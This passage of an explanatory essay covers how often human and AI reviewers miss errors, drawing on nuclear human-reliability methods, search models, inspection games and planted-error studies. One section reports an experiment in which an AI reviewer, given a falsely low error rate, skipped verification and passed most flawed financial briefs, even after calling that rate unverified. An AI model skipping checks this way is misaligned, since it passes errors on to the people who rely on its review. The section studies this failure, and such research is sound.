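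Even zero covariance would not guarantee the 6% figure once the researcher can see the AI's output. In the sequential model, 6% requires that she never fails on a hazard the AI has flagged and still misses only 20% of those it has not. Suppose instead that she dismisses half of the correct flags on hazards she had not noticed herself. She then fails on 10% of flagged hazards, which adds 7 percentage points and brings the total to 13%. If she also takes the absence of a flag as reassurance and misses 40% of unflagged hazards, the total rises to 19%, almost the 20% she would miss without the AI, even though the AI is as accurate as before. Radpour acknowledges that the gain depends on whether people act on the AI's prompts, and that uncritical deference would be the most dangerous case. He also calls for benchmarks that measure how human and AI errors are correlated, a measurement his own figure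 lacks.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that when software must be extremely reliable, experiments cannot establish that separately written versions fail independently, and that the arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it as an axiom. Joint miss rates of several per cent are much easier to observe. If researchers and the AI each examined the same 1,000 hazards separately, about 60 joint misses would support multiplying their miss rates, while 150 would show that the misses are not independent. A second test, in which researchers could see the AI's output as they worked, would show how many hazards they miss in practice.

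## Adding a second reviewer: models of dependence

In the worked example, a second reviewer with the same 20% miss rate would cut the undetected errors from 100 to 20 if she caught the first reviewer's misses as reliably as she catches errors in general. She may catch fewer, because the errors he missed are probably harder than average. She may also use the same checklist as he did, or read less closely because she knows that someone competent has already reviewed the work.

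Nuclear engineers have had to quantify this effect because a reactor's safety can depend on whether one person catches another's mistake. Their best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories presented it in 1962, during work on nuclear weapons assembly, and it was still the most widely used method of its kind fifty years later (Boring, 2012, *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*). *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) explains how to apply it to power plants.

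### Event trees

In THERP, an analyst draws a tree in which each fork represents a task that someone performs correctly or incorrectly. The probabilities at each fork add up to 1, and the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. As with the audit risk model, this product is correct even if the tasks are dependent, as long as each probability is conditional on everything earlier in the path.

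Swain and Guttmann give the example of an operator who has to reopen two neighbouring valves after maintenance. He forgets each valve 1% of the time, and the system fails only if he forgets both. If the lapses were independent, he would forget both 0.01% of the time. But if forgetting one valve always means forgetting the other, he forgets both 1% of the time, a hundred times as often.

In another example, a technician who calibrates three devices sets up his test equipment wrongly 1% of the time. Swain and Guttmann assume that when this happens, he will adjust the first device without suspecting anything. Having to adjust the second as well makes him suspicious 90% of the time, and if it doesn't, the third won't either. The probability that he miscalibrates all three is therefore 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1, or 0.1%. If he instead made three independent mistakes with a probability of 1% each, the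 probability of all three would be one in a million.

### How often a checker misses another person's error

The handbook includes estimates of how often a checker fails to detect someone else's error:

| Type of check | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 10% |
| Routine check without written materials | 20% |
| One-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 5% |
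| Hands-on check in which the checker takes measurements | 1% |
| Second check of the same routine work | about 50% |
| Check by a partner who also reads out the instructions | about 50% |

These figures are rough, with uncertainty ranges of 5% to 50% for a routine check with a checklist and 10% to 90% for one without written materials. Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from studies in which industrial inspectors found 30% to 90% of defects, and from their own experience in weapons production. They took the 10% estimate for routine checks with a checklist from an earlier reactor safety study. They halved it for one-off checks, because an unusual request makes people more alert, and doubled it for routine checks without written materials.

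They attribute the high miss rates to checkers who trust the operator, expect the work to be correct, and therefore often overlook errors in plain view. A checker may take extra care if the operator is a novice. They give people little or no credit for checking their own work.

Swain and Guttmann reject the idea that a check can do more harm than good by making the first person careless. If the checker misses 10% of errors, the first person would have to make ten times as many before the check did more harm than good, and they knew of no such case in the work they covered. The argument is weaker when the checker misses more. If the checker misses half of all errors, the first person would only have to make twice as many.

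In an experiment that Harris and Chaney published in 1969, experienced inspectors at an electronics plant found 45% of the defects in the first inspection and about 15% more in each of the next two. After the sixth, further inspections found practically nothing. If the 15% is a share of all defects, the second inspection found 15 of every 55 that remained, so the miss rate rose from 55% to 73%. The third found 15 of the remaining 40, a miss rate of about 63%. On that assumption, 25% of the defects were left after three inspections, whereas three independent inspections, each with a miss rate of 55%, would have left 17%.

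Swain and Guttmann expected repeated checks to work less well in a power plant than in the experiment. The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge, whereas the third person to check a routine job may regard the check as "make-work". Swain and Guttmann therefore recommend giving no credit for more than two checkers. The experiment doesn't show whether the later inspectors tried less hard, because the first inspection would have removed the easiest defects.

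### The five levels of dependence

If data exist on how often a second person fails after a first has failed, Swain and Guttmann want analysts to use them. Otherwise the analyst can choose one of five levels of dependence. Let N be the second reviewer's miss rate when nothing about the first reviewer affects her. The table gives her miss rate on errors that the first reviewer missed, and the share of all errors that both miss if the first reviewer's miss rate is also N:

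| Dependence | Miss rate after a first miss | N = 20% | Both miss | N = 1% | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 20% | 4% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 24% | 4.8% | 6% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 31% | 6.3% | 15% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 60% | 12% | 50.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% | 100% | 1% |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the five formulas are versions of a single one:

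miss rate after a first miss = N + d × (1 − N)

The weight d is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. The second reviewer behaves as if she copied the first reviewer's result with probability d and otherwise worked independently. This also fits the handbook's formulas for success, in which the second reviewer misses an error that the first caught with probability (1 − d) × N. Her miss rate is therefore higher by d when the first reviewer misses the error than when the first reviewer catches it, so d plays the same role as t(x) in the model of breast-cancer screening.

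Dependence has the largest relative effect when N is small, because as N approaches zero, the second reviewer's miss rate after a first miss approaches d rather than zero. Going from zero to high dependence triples the share of errors that both reviewers miss when N is 20%, and multiplies it by about 50 when N is 1%. If an organisation reduces both reviewers' miss rates from 20% to 1%, the share of errors that both miss falls to 1/400 of its previous level if the reviewers are independent, but only to about 1/24 with high dependence. Once reviewers are good, making the second check less like the first may help more than further training.

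### Choosing a level

According to Swain and Guttmann, dependence increases when tasks are close together in time or space, when they serve related functions, and when the people doing them have similar training, status and responsibilities. They advise analysts who are unsure between two levels of dependence to choose the higher.

They illustrate the levels with someone who checks his own tax return. If he adds a column of figures from top to bottom twice in a row, dependence is high. Adding from bottom to top the second time lowers it, but not to zero, because he may misread a handwritten 3 as an 8 both times. If he waits a day and repeats the work without looking at the first attempt, the two results are practically independent. Waiting helps much less with an ambiguous instruction on the form, which he will probably misread the same way, so dependence for that error is high or complete.

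The weights are also a matter of judgment. Swain and Guttmann tried a logarithmic scale, but for two tasks with an error probability of 0.3% each, it gave a joint probability of only 0.004% under low dependence, which they considered unrealistic. They also tried dividing the range into quarters, but this made low dependence too different from zero dependence. The weights they adopted give about 0.016% for the same two tasks.

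This is somewhat circular, since the formulas' estimate of how often two people fail together depends on what Swain and Guttmann already found believable. They called the values interim, but according to Yang and Park, analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

### Negative dependence and the limits of probability

None of the five levels allows the second reviewer's probability of missing an error that the first reviewer missed to fall below N. Swain and Guttmann recognised that people may take extra care after a mistake, and that rivals may try to outdo each other, but they left out negative dependence because they thought it rare in the cooperative atmosphere of a power plant. It is easier to imagine in document review, where a lawyer and an accountant reading the same contract may each catch what the other overlooks. The covariance between their misses would then be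 negative. Ignoring this is cautious, but the estimate then leaves out the benefit of pairing people with different skills.

Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, criticise this omission and argue that THERP can break the laws of probability. Suppose the first reviewer misses 20% of errors and the second misses 5% overall. The second can't miss everything the first missed, because she would then miss at least 20% overall. She can miss at most 5/20, or 25%, of the errors the first missed, yet THERP's formula for high dependence gives 52.5%. Herberger and Boring would instead define high dependence as halfway between independence and the maximum, which is 15% here.

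The objection is correct if N is the second reviewer's overall miss rate in the working process. Swain and Guttmann, however, define N for a task in isolation, and dependence can change the overall rate without contradiction. Under high dependence, a reviewer who misses 5% alone would miss 12.5% when paired with the weaker colleague, because half the time she would in effect copy his result. Herberger and Boring's numerical comparison exaggerates the conflict because it sets joint probabilities beside conditional ones. Anyone using the formulas therefore needs to know whether N comes from a reviewer working alone or already working alongside the other.

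### Minimum joint probabilities

Even with some dependence, multiplying the failure probabilities of several people soon gives very small numbers. Three independent reviewers who each miss 1% of errors would all miss the same error only once in a million times. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore suggested a minimum of about 1 in 100,000 for the combined probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence, unless the analyst can justify a lower value (described in Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016, *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*). The stated reason was that unmodelled causes of failure, such as a heart attack, are hard to rule out. Some later guidance lowered the minimum to 1 in a million.

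Presley and colleagues think the NRC may have meant the figure as a prompt to look for overlooked dependence, but many analysts treated it as an absolute limit. A limit is useful because, without one, software may drop a very improbable sequence from the final results, and a reviewer or regulator would never see that someone had wrongly assumed independence. It also helps because methods for estimating dependence vary widely in quality and leave out influences such as a poor safety culture.

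But a universal minimum can distort the results. Suppose two accident sequences each receive the minimum of 1 in 100,000 to account for the chance that a crew member has a heart attack. The model adds them to get 2 in 100,000, but the correct total is 1 in 100,000 because a single heart attack would cause both failures. A minimum can also make a sequence with four or five chances of recovery look as dangerous as one with two or three. And the plant's managers cannot use it to decide what to improve.

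In ordinary review, putting a known shared cause into the event tree is better than imposing a minimum on the probability of a joint miss. If there is a 0.1% chance that all three reviewers receive an outdated document and therefore miss the error, the probability of a joint miss is at least 0.1%, a thousand times the estimate that assumes independence. An analyst can also see from the tree that checking the version number would reduce this risk.

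### The NRC's later model

In the NRC's newer method, analysts give reasons for dependence instead of choosing a general level. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, tell them to start with how the first failure changes the situation for the second task. The failure may leave less time or create extra work. The people involved may misunderstand what is happening in the same way, or compete for the same staff and tools. Analysts look for such effects wherever two tasks share systems, location, personnel or procedures, or occur close together in time.

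If the tasks turn out to be neither independent nor completely dependent, the analyst can do a quick screening. This means identifying each factor that applies, rating its effect as low, medium or high, and looking up the corresponding probability. The adjusted failure probability is

1 − (1 − N) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities for the separate factors. Suppose that a second reviewer has an N of 1%, that sharing a checklist adds a factor of 5%, and that a shortened deadline adds one of 10%. (These values are invented.) Her miss rate after a first miss is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 15%.

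With a single factor of 5%, this formula is identical to THERP's formula for low dependence. The main change is therefore in the reasoning that leads to the numbers. Someone who disagrees with an estimate can challenge a specific factor, and a manager can try to remove it. For a more precise result, the analyst can recalculate the second probability under the changed conditions. But the method still models only increases in the probability of failure, so it does not resolve the complaint about negative dependence.

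### Estimating dependence from data

Yang and Park try to replace the judged weights with measured ones. Rearranging the general formula gives

d = (miss rate after a first miss − N) / (1 − N)

They applied this to students operating a simulated reactor during start-up. For each pair of actions, they counted how many of the students who failed the first also failed the second. The weights for eight example pairs ranged from 20% to 100%. Six were about 33% or higher, well above THERP's 5% for low dependence and 14% for moderate dependence.

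These results are very uncertain. Each is based on only 12 to 16 students, of whom one or two failed both actions. In the pair with the lowest weight, five students failed the first action and one of them also failed the second. If two of the five had failed the second, the weight would have doubled to 40%. Yang and Park also had to take their value for N, 0.1%, from another method, because every action in the experiment might already reflect the effects of earlier ones. And they set negative estimates to zero, so they could not detect negative dependence.

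A further problem for review is that the same student performed both actions, so the weights describe how one person's failures are related. A second person might behave differently. The electronics inspections are closer to review. If a fresh inspection would have missed 55% of the defects, the second inspection's miss rate of 73% gives a weight of (0.73 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 40%, between moderate and high dependence. This is only one old experiment, but it suggests that an analyst shouldn't assume low dependence for repeated inspections without evidence.

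### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two reviewers who work separately can also compare their findings to estimate how many errors remain. The mathematician George Pólya published a formula for this in 1976, using proofreading as his example. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some and counting how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch.

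Suppose reviewer A finds 60 errors, reviewer B finds 50, and 40 of these are the same. A found 40 of B's 50 errors, or 80%. If A and B are independent, B's errors are a fair sample of all errors, so A must have found about 80% of the total. Since A found 60, the total is about 75. Together they found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different errors, which leaves 5. In general,

errors remaining = (A − C) × (B − C) / C

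where A and B are the numbers each reviewer found and C is the number they have in common.

This method is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the error rate or either reviewer's miss rate in advance. But the estimate is sensitive to the overlap. If the reviewers had 35 errors in common instead of 40, the estimate would rise from 5 to about 11, and with 45 it would fall below 2. Someone also has to confirm that the reported errors are real, because a false alarm raised by only one reviewer makes the overlap look smaller and the estimate too high.

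Positive dependence has the opposite effect. If the same errors are easy for both reviewers, the errors B finds are mostly ones A would find too. A's 80% success rate on those errors is then higher than A's rate on all errors, so the estimated total is too low.

Suppose there are really 80 errors, half of them easy and half hard. A finds all 40 easy errors and 20 of the hard ones. B finds 30 easy errors and 20 hard ones. Within each group their misses are independent, so both find the same 30 easy errors and 10 hard ones. The counts are again 60, 50 and 40, and the formula again gives 5 remaining errors, but the true number is 10. A little dependence is enough to produce this difference. B misses 10 of the 20 errors that A missed and 20 of the 60 that A found, so d is 50% − 33%, or about 17%, only slightly above THERP's moderate level.

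If the reviewers have complementary strengths, the overlap is smaller than independence implies and the formula overestimates the number of errors remaining. The three counts don't show which case applies. Adding 20 errors that neither reviewer could recognise would raise the true number remaining from 10 to 30, but the counts would still be 60 for A, 50 for B and 40 in common.

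## Models in which the reviewer chooses how hard to check

The models so far treat a reviewer's miss rate as fixed. But reviewers decide how long to look, based on how likely they think an error is and what they lose if one gets through. If errors become rarer, or the reward for catching them changes, the miss rate changes too. Multiplying this year's error rate by last year's miss rate can therefore give a badly wrong answer, even if both were measured accurately.

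### Checking as a search

In a 1946 report for the US Navy, B. O. Koopman worked out how the chance of finding a target grows with the time spent looking. If a searcher looks steadily and has no idea where the target is, the probability that she has not yet found it decays exponentially. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint by an independent researcher, applies this to people who check drafts written by AI. He assumes that a draft contains at most one error. Besides the error rate, e, the model has four quantities:

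- V is the number of minutes the reviewer spends checking.
- κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error the reviewer finds.
- c is the number of minutes an undetected error costs later, which is more than R.

The miss rate is then a result of the reviewer's choice of V:

miss rate = exp(−V/κ)

If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer who checks for 5 minutes misses 37% of errors, and one who checks for 10 minutes misses 14%. The expected cost of a draft, apart from the time spent producing it, is

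V + e × R + e × (c − R) × exp(−V/κ)

When the reviewer starts checking, each extra minute saves e × (c − R) / κ minutes on average. Checking is worthwhile only if this is more than one minute, which gives the *break-even error rate*:

break-even error rate = κ / (c − R)

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, so the break-even error rate is 5/590, or 0.85%. If fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error, a reviewer minimises total time by not checking any of them.

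If the error rate is higher, she should continue until another minute of checking saves exactly one minute. At that point her miss rate equals the break-even error rate divided by e. The escape rate is e times the miss rate, so e cancels out and the escape rate is 0.85%, however many drafts contain errors:

| Error rate | Checking time | Miss rate | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 4% | 0.85% |
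| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 17% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 100% | 0.5% |

Under this model, better drafts save the reviewer time but do not reduce the number of undetected errors until the reviewer stops checking. Each tenfold fall in the error rate saves 11.5 minutes (κ × ln 10), as long as the rate stays above break-even. An organisation could reduce the escape rate by making errors quicker to find, for example by having the author link each figure to its source. Halving κ would halve the escape rate to 0.42%.

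In laboratory search tasks, people also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In Lijo's model, however, the reviewer misses a larger share of errors because she sensibly decides to spend less time looking.

This is a problem for anyone who measures the miss rate separately from the error rate. Suppose a manager measures a miss rate of 8% when 10% of drafts contain an error. A new drafting tool then reduces the error rate to 1%, and he multiplies the two figures to estimate an escape rate of 0.08%. But the reviewer has cut her checking to less than a minute, and the true escape rate is still 0.85%, about ten times his estimate. Planting errors could mislead him in the same way. If he plants enough to bring the error rate back to 10%, and the reviewer notices that errors have become common, she will check for 12 minutes again during the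 test.

In this model, errors and misses can also be negatively correlated, because a reviewer who knows which items are riskier checks them harder. In the earlier batch, half the items had a 2% chance of containing an error and half an 8% chance. A reviewer who can tell the two halves apart will miss 42% of the errors in the first half and 11% in the second. Multiplying the averages (5% and 26%) predicts an escape rate of 1.3%, but the actual rate is 0.85%. This assumes that errors take equally long to find in both halves, and more will escape if they take longer to find in the riskier half.

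### What happens when the reviewer trusts the work too much

A reviewer rarely knows the true error rate. Suppose she believes it is a tenth of what it really is:

| True error rate | Time, accurate belief | Escape rate | Time, over-trust | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% | 4.3 minutes | 8.5% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% | 0 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |

When the true rate is above 8.5%, she lets through ten times as many errors as a well-informed reviewer would. Between 0.85% and 8.5%, she doesn't check at all, so every error escapes. Below 0.85%, over-trust makes no difference, because a well-informed reviewer wouldn't check either.

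She also looks more productive to a manager who measures only her working time. At a 20% error rate she finishes each draft about 12 minutes sooner, including the time she saves on repairs, but once the time later lost to the extra errors is included, each draft takes 33.5 minutes more. A reviewer who makes the opposite mistake, believing the error rate is ten times higher than it is, wastes only about 7 minutes per draft.

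An organisation therefore needs a lot of evidence to justify not checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, it would need to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

### Which results depend on the search curve

The constant escape rate is the result most sensitive to the model's assumptions. Lijo repeated the calculation with curves on which the chance of finding an error in the next minute falls or rises during the search. It might fall because the reviewer finds the easy errors first, or rise because she needs time to understand the draft. In both cases the escape rate changed with the error rate. On the falling curve he used, checking is so productive at first that a brief look is always worthwhile, so there is no break-even error rate.

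If the reviewer stops as soon as she finds an error, instead of spending a fixed time on each draft, the result is close to the original one. Her escape rate is 0.84% when 2% of drafts contain an error and 0.60% when 30% do, so better drafts would lead to slightly more undetected errors.

The direction of the over-trust effect is more robust. The value of an extra minute of checking is proportional to the error rate the reviewer expects, so expecting fewer errors never justifies a longer check, whatever the curve. Lijo proves that over-trust never increases checking time or reduces the number of escaped errors. Over-trust made the work faster and worse in 11 of 12 comparisons using the other two curves, and had no effect in the remaining one.

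All versions of the model leave out false alarms and assume that repairs introduce no new errors. Checking is therefore less valuable than the formulas predict when the reviewer often "corrects" things that were right.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions by having one AI model review financial briefs drafted by another. Each brief contained nine figures from three companies' quarterly reports, and some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up the original figures one at a time. Lijo instructed it to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and an undetected error as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs contained an error.

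When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. The model predicts a gradual increase, but in 96% of reviews the reviewer checked either everything or nothing. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews. At 5% it checked every figure in just over half, and at 10% or more it checked every figure in all of them.

He then gave the reviewer 40 drafts, 30% of which contained an error, but told it that the error rate was 3%. It made no lookups in 29 of the reviews, and 22.5% of the drafts passed with an error, so it missed 75% of the drafts that had one. When he told it the true rate for the same drafts, it missed none.

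The AI reviewer was just as good at recognising errors when it checked. Across all versions of this test, it corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a figure that exposed the error. All 16 errors that escaped were in reviews where it looked up no such figure. A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called that rate unverified and then checked nothing.

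The experiment provides no direct evidence about people, because its only reviewer was a model that was given explicit costs in its instructions and could do the arithmetic. It also couldn't properly test whether the escape rate stays constant, because nine lookups were enough to find every planted error, whereas in the theoretical model even a long search can miss one.

### A reviewer who bears only part of the cost

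Lijo's reviewer minimises everyone's costs, including those that fall on people she never meets. A real reviewer may care mainly about her own time. Suppose she bears only a fifth of the later cost, or 120 of the 600 minutes, and still has to do all the checking and repairs herself. Her break-even error rate is then 5 / (120 − 10) = 5/110, or about 4.5%. (This is arithmetic on Lijo's model rather than a result he reports, and the match with the 4.5% in his experiment is a coincidence.)

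If 5% of drafts contain an error, she will check each one for about half a minute and miss 91% of the errors. The escape rate will be 4.5%, more than five times what it would be if she bore the full loss. If her share of the later loss fell below 2.5%, or 15 minutes, she wouldn't check even if she knew every draft contained an error.

She would behave the same way if she bore the full cost but believed the error rate was about a fifth of its true value. A manager who sees her rushing can't tell from her checking time alone whether she trusts the author too much or has too little at stake. The remedies differ, since telling her the true error rate helps only if she trusts the author too much.

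The organisation could instead pay her for each error she finds. A payment worth 480 minutes would make up for the part of the loss she doesn't bear and bring the break-even rate back to 0.85%. But it would give her a reason to report errors that aren't there, which the model doesn't allow for. Similar conflicts arise when a company pays its own auditor, and researchers have studied them in the field.

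### When the producer responds to the checks

In Lijo's model, the error rate doesn't depend on how hard the reviewer checks. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, but a producer tempted to cut corners will think about the chance of getting caught, as the passengers do at Kinney's airport checkpoint.

Game theorists call this situation an *inspection game*. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, set out the standard version, with citizens who may commit crimes and inspectors who may look for them. The same structure fits a producer and a reviewer. Suppose cutting corners gains the producer 20 points, and getting caught costs a penalty of 40. Checking costs the reviewer 5 points, and catching the producer earns her 50. A check always reveals cut corners. In each cell below, the producer's payoff comes first:

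| | Reviewer checks | Reviewer skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| Producer cuts corners | −20, 45 | 20, 0 |
| Producer works properly | 0, −5 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the reviewer always checks, the producer works properly, so the reviewer has no reason to check. If she stops, the producer cuts corners, which gives her a reason to check again. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between their two options.

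Let x be the probability that the producer cuts corners and y the probability that the reviewer checks. The reviewer is indifferent when 50x − 5 = 0, so x is 10%. The producer is indifferent when 20 − 40y = 0, so y is 50%. In general,

rate of cut corners = cost of checking / reward for catching

rate of checking = gain from cutting corners / penalty

Like Lijo's break-even error rate, the first formula divides the cost of checking by the benefit of finding an error. But here the producer drives the error rate to the level at which the reviewer is indifferent between checking and not checking.

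The penalty appears only in the second formula. If management raises it from 40 to 100, the reviewer checks 20% of the time instead of 50%, and the producer still cuts corners 10% of the time. The larger penalty may deter the producer at first, but the reviewer then finds less and checks less, until cutting corners is worth the risk again. The larger penalty therefore raises the escape rate from 5% (10% × 50%) to 8% (10% × 80%).

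Multiplying the two rates is correct in both cases because the players choose independently. But it would be a mistake to assume that the reviewer will keep checking at the old rate after the penalty changes. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, because it treats another person's decisions as a fact of nature, like the chance of rain. His main example is speeding drivers and the police, but he also applies the result to hierarchies. He argues that larger rewards and penalties for subordinates reduce how much a manager needs to monitor them, without improving their behaviour. To change their behaviour, the manager should change the payoffs of whoever does the monitoring. In the example, doubling the reviewer's reward to 100 lowers the rate of cut corners to 5%.

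### Objections to the penalty result

The result depends on the penalty having no effect on the reviewer's own payoff. In the version analysed by Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, the inspector collects the fine and suffers a loss equal to the violator's gain when a violation goes undetected. A check also detects a violation only some of the time. The violation rate is then

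cost of checking / (detection probability × (gain + fine))

With a checking cost of 5, a gain of 20 from a violation and a detection probability of 80%, raising the fine from 40 to 100 halves both the violation rate, from 10.4% to 5.2%, and the inspection rate, from 42% to 21%. Few reviewers collect fines, but some may get more credit for exposing a serious offence than a minor one, which would have a similar effect.

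The reviewer may also be able to commit in advance to a rate of checking. If she checks 55% of the work when the penalty is 40, cutting corners loses the producer 2 points on average, so he stops. With a penalty of 100, checking 25% of the work is enough. A larger penalty then works as its supporters want, because the reviewer can deter all corner-cutting with less checking. Tsebelis objects that once people stop breaking the rules, the police will want to relax. This is a good objection if the reviewer can break her promise whenever she likes, but it is weaker if a computer selects the items and a manager confirms that she checked them.

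Tsebelis also argues that the players don't need to be very rational, since people who switch to whatever has worked better should reach the same equilibrium. Ishikawa and Fontanari found otherwise when they simulated limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers. Crime and inspection rates cycled around the equilibrium until chance eliminated one of the strategies, which could not return because no one was left to copy. Crime was more likely to die out when penalties were high or only slightly larger than the gain from crime, and most likely to take over when penalties were in between.

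When inspectors were very rare, the size of the penalty stopped mattering. If crime started below the rate at which inspection becomes worthwhile, the population ended up entirely criminal. This fits the model's equations, in which a small group of inspectors changes behaviour faster than a large group of citizens, so the inspectors can give up before crime rises. But these outcomes are permanent only because the simulated people never experiment. In a real organisation, someone would probably start checking again after a scandal.

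Laboratory experiments support part of the theory. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people in Leipzig play 30 rounds of an inspection game for real money. Some could steal from each other, and others could pay to inspect them. A theft gained 5 points, and the penalty was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. In theory, the higher penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%. Thefts also fell, and inspections fell by less than predicted. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, reports the same pattern and adds that people learn slowly in this situation.

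*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) then tested the other half of the theory with 200 people. Raising the inspectors' reward reduced theft, as Tsebelis would expect, but it also led to more inspections, which the equilibrium does not predict. People therefore seem to respond to both their own incentives and their opponents'. In practice, a larger penalty will probably deter some producers and also make some reviewers less careful, and we can't tell from the model which effect will be larger.

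Tsebelis defended his result in *Penalty and Crime* (1993), reaching the same conclusion with players who don't know each other's payoffs and with more than two strategies. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds the game using findings mainly from UK studies and concludes that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all. The disagreement is largely about which payoffs are realistic, so anyone applying the game to a review process would first have to find out what its reviewers gain and lose.

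A manager who wants to reward reviewers also has to know how hard they are checking. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that can see only how many offenders its monitor catches. A low number is ambiguous because the monitor will catch few people if he hardly looks or if he looks so hard that almost nobody offends. When two levels of effort produce the same number, the authority can get the monitor to provide only the lower one, unless the monitor cares strongly about preventing offences. Raising the expected punishment can then reduce deterrence. A manager who sees only a reviewer's reports faces the same ambiguity when the reviewer reports no errors.

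### How better automated checks can reduce human skill

Effort can change from one day to the next, but skill takes longer to build and to lose. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that decides how much to spend on keeping its reviewers in practice when an automated checker does much of the work. They use the signal detection model described earlier, with a fixed false-alarm rate of 5%. The squares of the sensitivities add up:

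d′² = 0.25 + human skill + automated checker

The 0.25 represents what people can detect without specialist training. In the paper's middle case, human skill is 2.46 and the checker adds 6.25. People alone detect 50.0% of errors, and people with the checker detect 91.1%. One more unit of skill would raise detection by about 11 percentage points without the checker but about 2 points with it. With a checker that adds 16, the gain would be about 0.1 points. The organisation therefore has less reason to pay for practice as the checker improves.

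Gan and Gan calculated how this would affect organisations with three different checkers. These figures are the output of a model with invented parameters, not measurements:

| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Strongest checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine practice kept | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
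| Errors detected after 10 periods without it | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

With the strongest checker, the miss rate rises from 0.7% to 78.5% when the checker stops working after a long period of normal operation. The gap between the organisations then narrows because they start rebuilding skill immediately. If new training took longer to have an effect, they would need more skill when the checker failed. For example, if reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period and new training first helps after four periods, an organisation needs about 37% more skill than the minimum at the time of failure.

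The organisation in this illustration foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of undetected errors. Even with the checker out of service 20% of the time, the strongest checker gives the lowest long-run average miss rate, at 8.8% compared with 15.0% for the weakest. During interruptions the order reverses, and the miss rate is 41.3% with the strongest checker and 23.0% with the weakest. Whether this trade is acceptable depends on whether the organisation cares about the average or needs to catch a minimum share of errors at all times. Guaranteeing at least 50% detection during any failure would add about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the strongest checker, and nothing to the costs of the other two.

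Conflicting incentives make the problem worse. If an organisation with the middle checker bears only 30% of the harm from undetected errors, it keeps much less skill, and its reviewers detect 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker fails. Reviewers can partly compensate during a failure by becoming more suspicious. With the strongest checker, accepting a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% raises initial detection from 21.5% to 50.6%.

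The main assumption is that human skill and the checker are substitutes. Some tools may instead be more useful to experts, and improving such a tool could give the organisation a reason to invest more in its people. Even in this model, skill and the checker can stop being substitutes if the checker is weak and the organisation tolerates very few false alarms. The formula for d′² also assumes that people and the checker contribute independent evidence, which is wrong if both rely on the same faulty reference material. Gan and Gan cite a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI detected less after AI had become routine than they had before, but acknowledge that the study can't separate lost skill from other changes. They propose introducing a checker to different teams in random order and regularly testing how well each team finds errors without it.

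## Experiments with planted errors: how often reviewers miss them

Experimenters who plant errors know where the errors are, so they can measure directly what share reviewers miss. Nobody can do this for ordinary work, because some missed errors are never found. In experiments with journal papers, spreadsheets and an AI system's assessments, people working alone missed between a third and three-quarters of the planted errors.

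### Journal referees

In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and sent it to a journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on about two errors each, a miss rate of about 75%. No reviewer found more than five, according to the overview *The Peer Review Process*.

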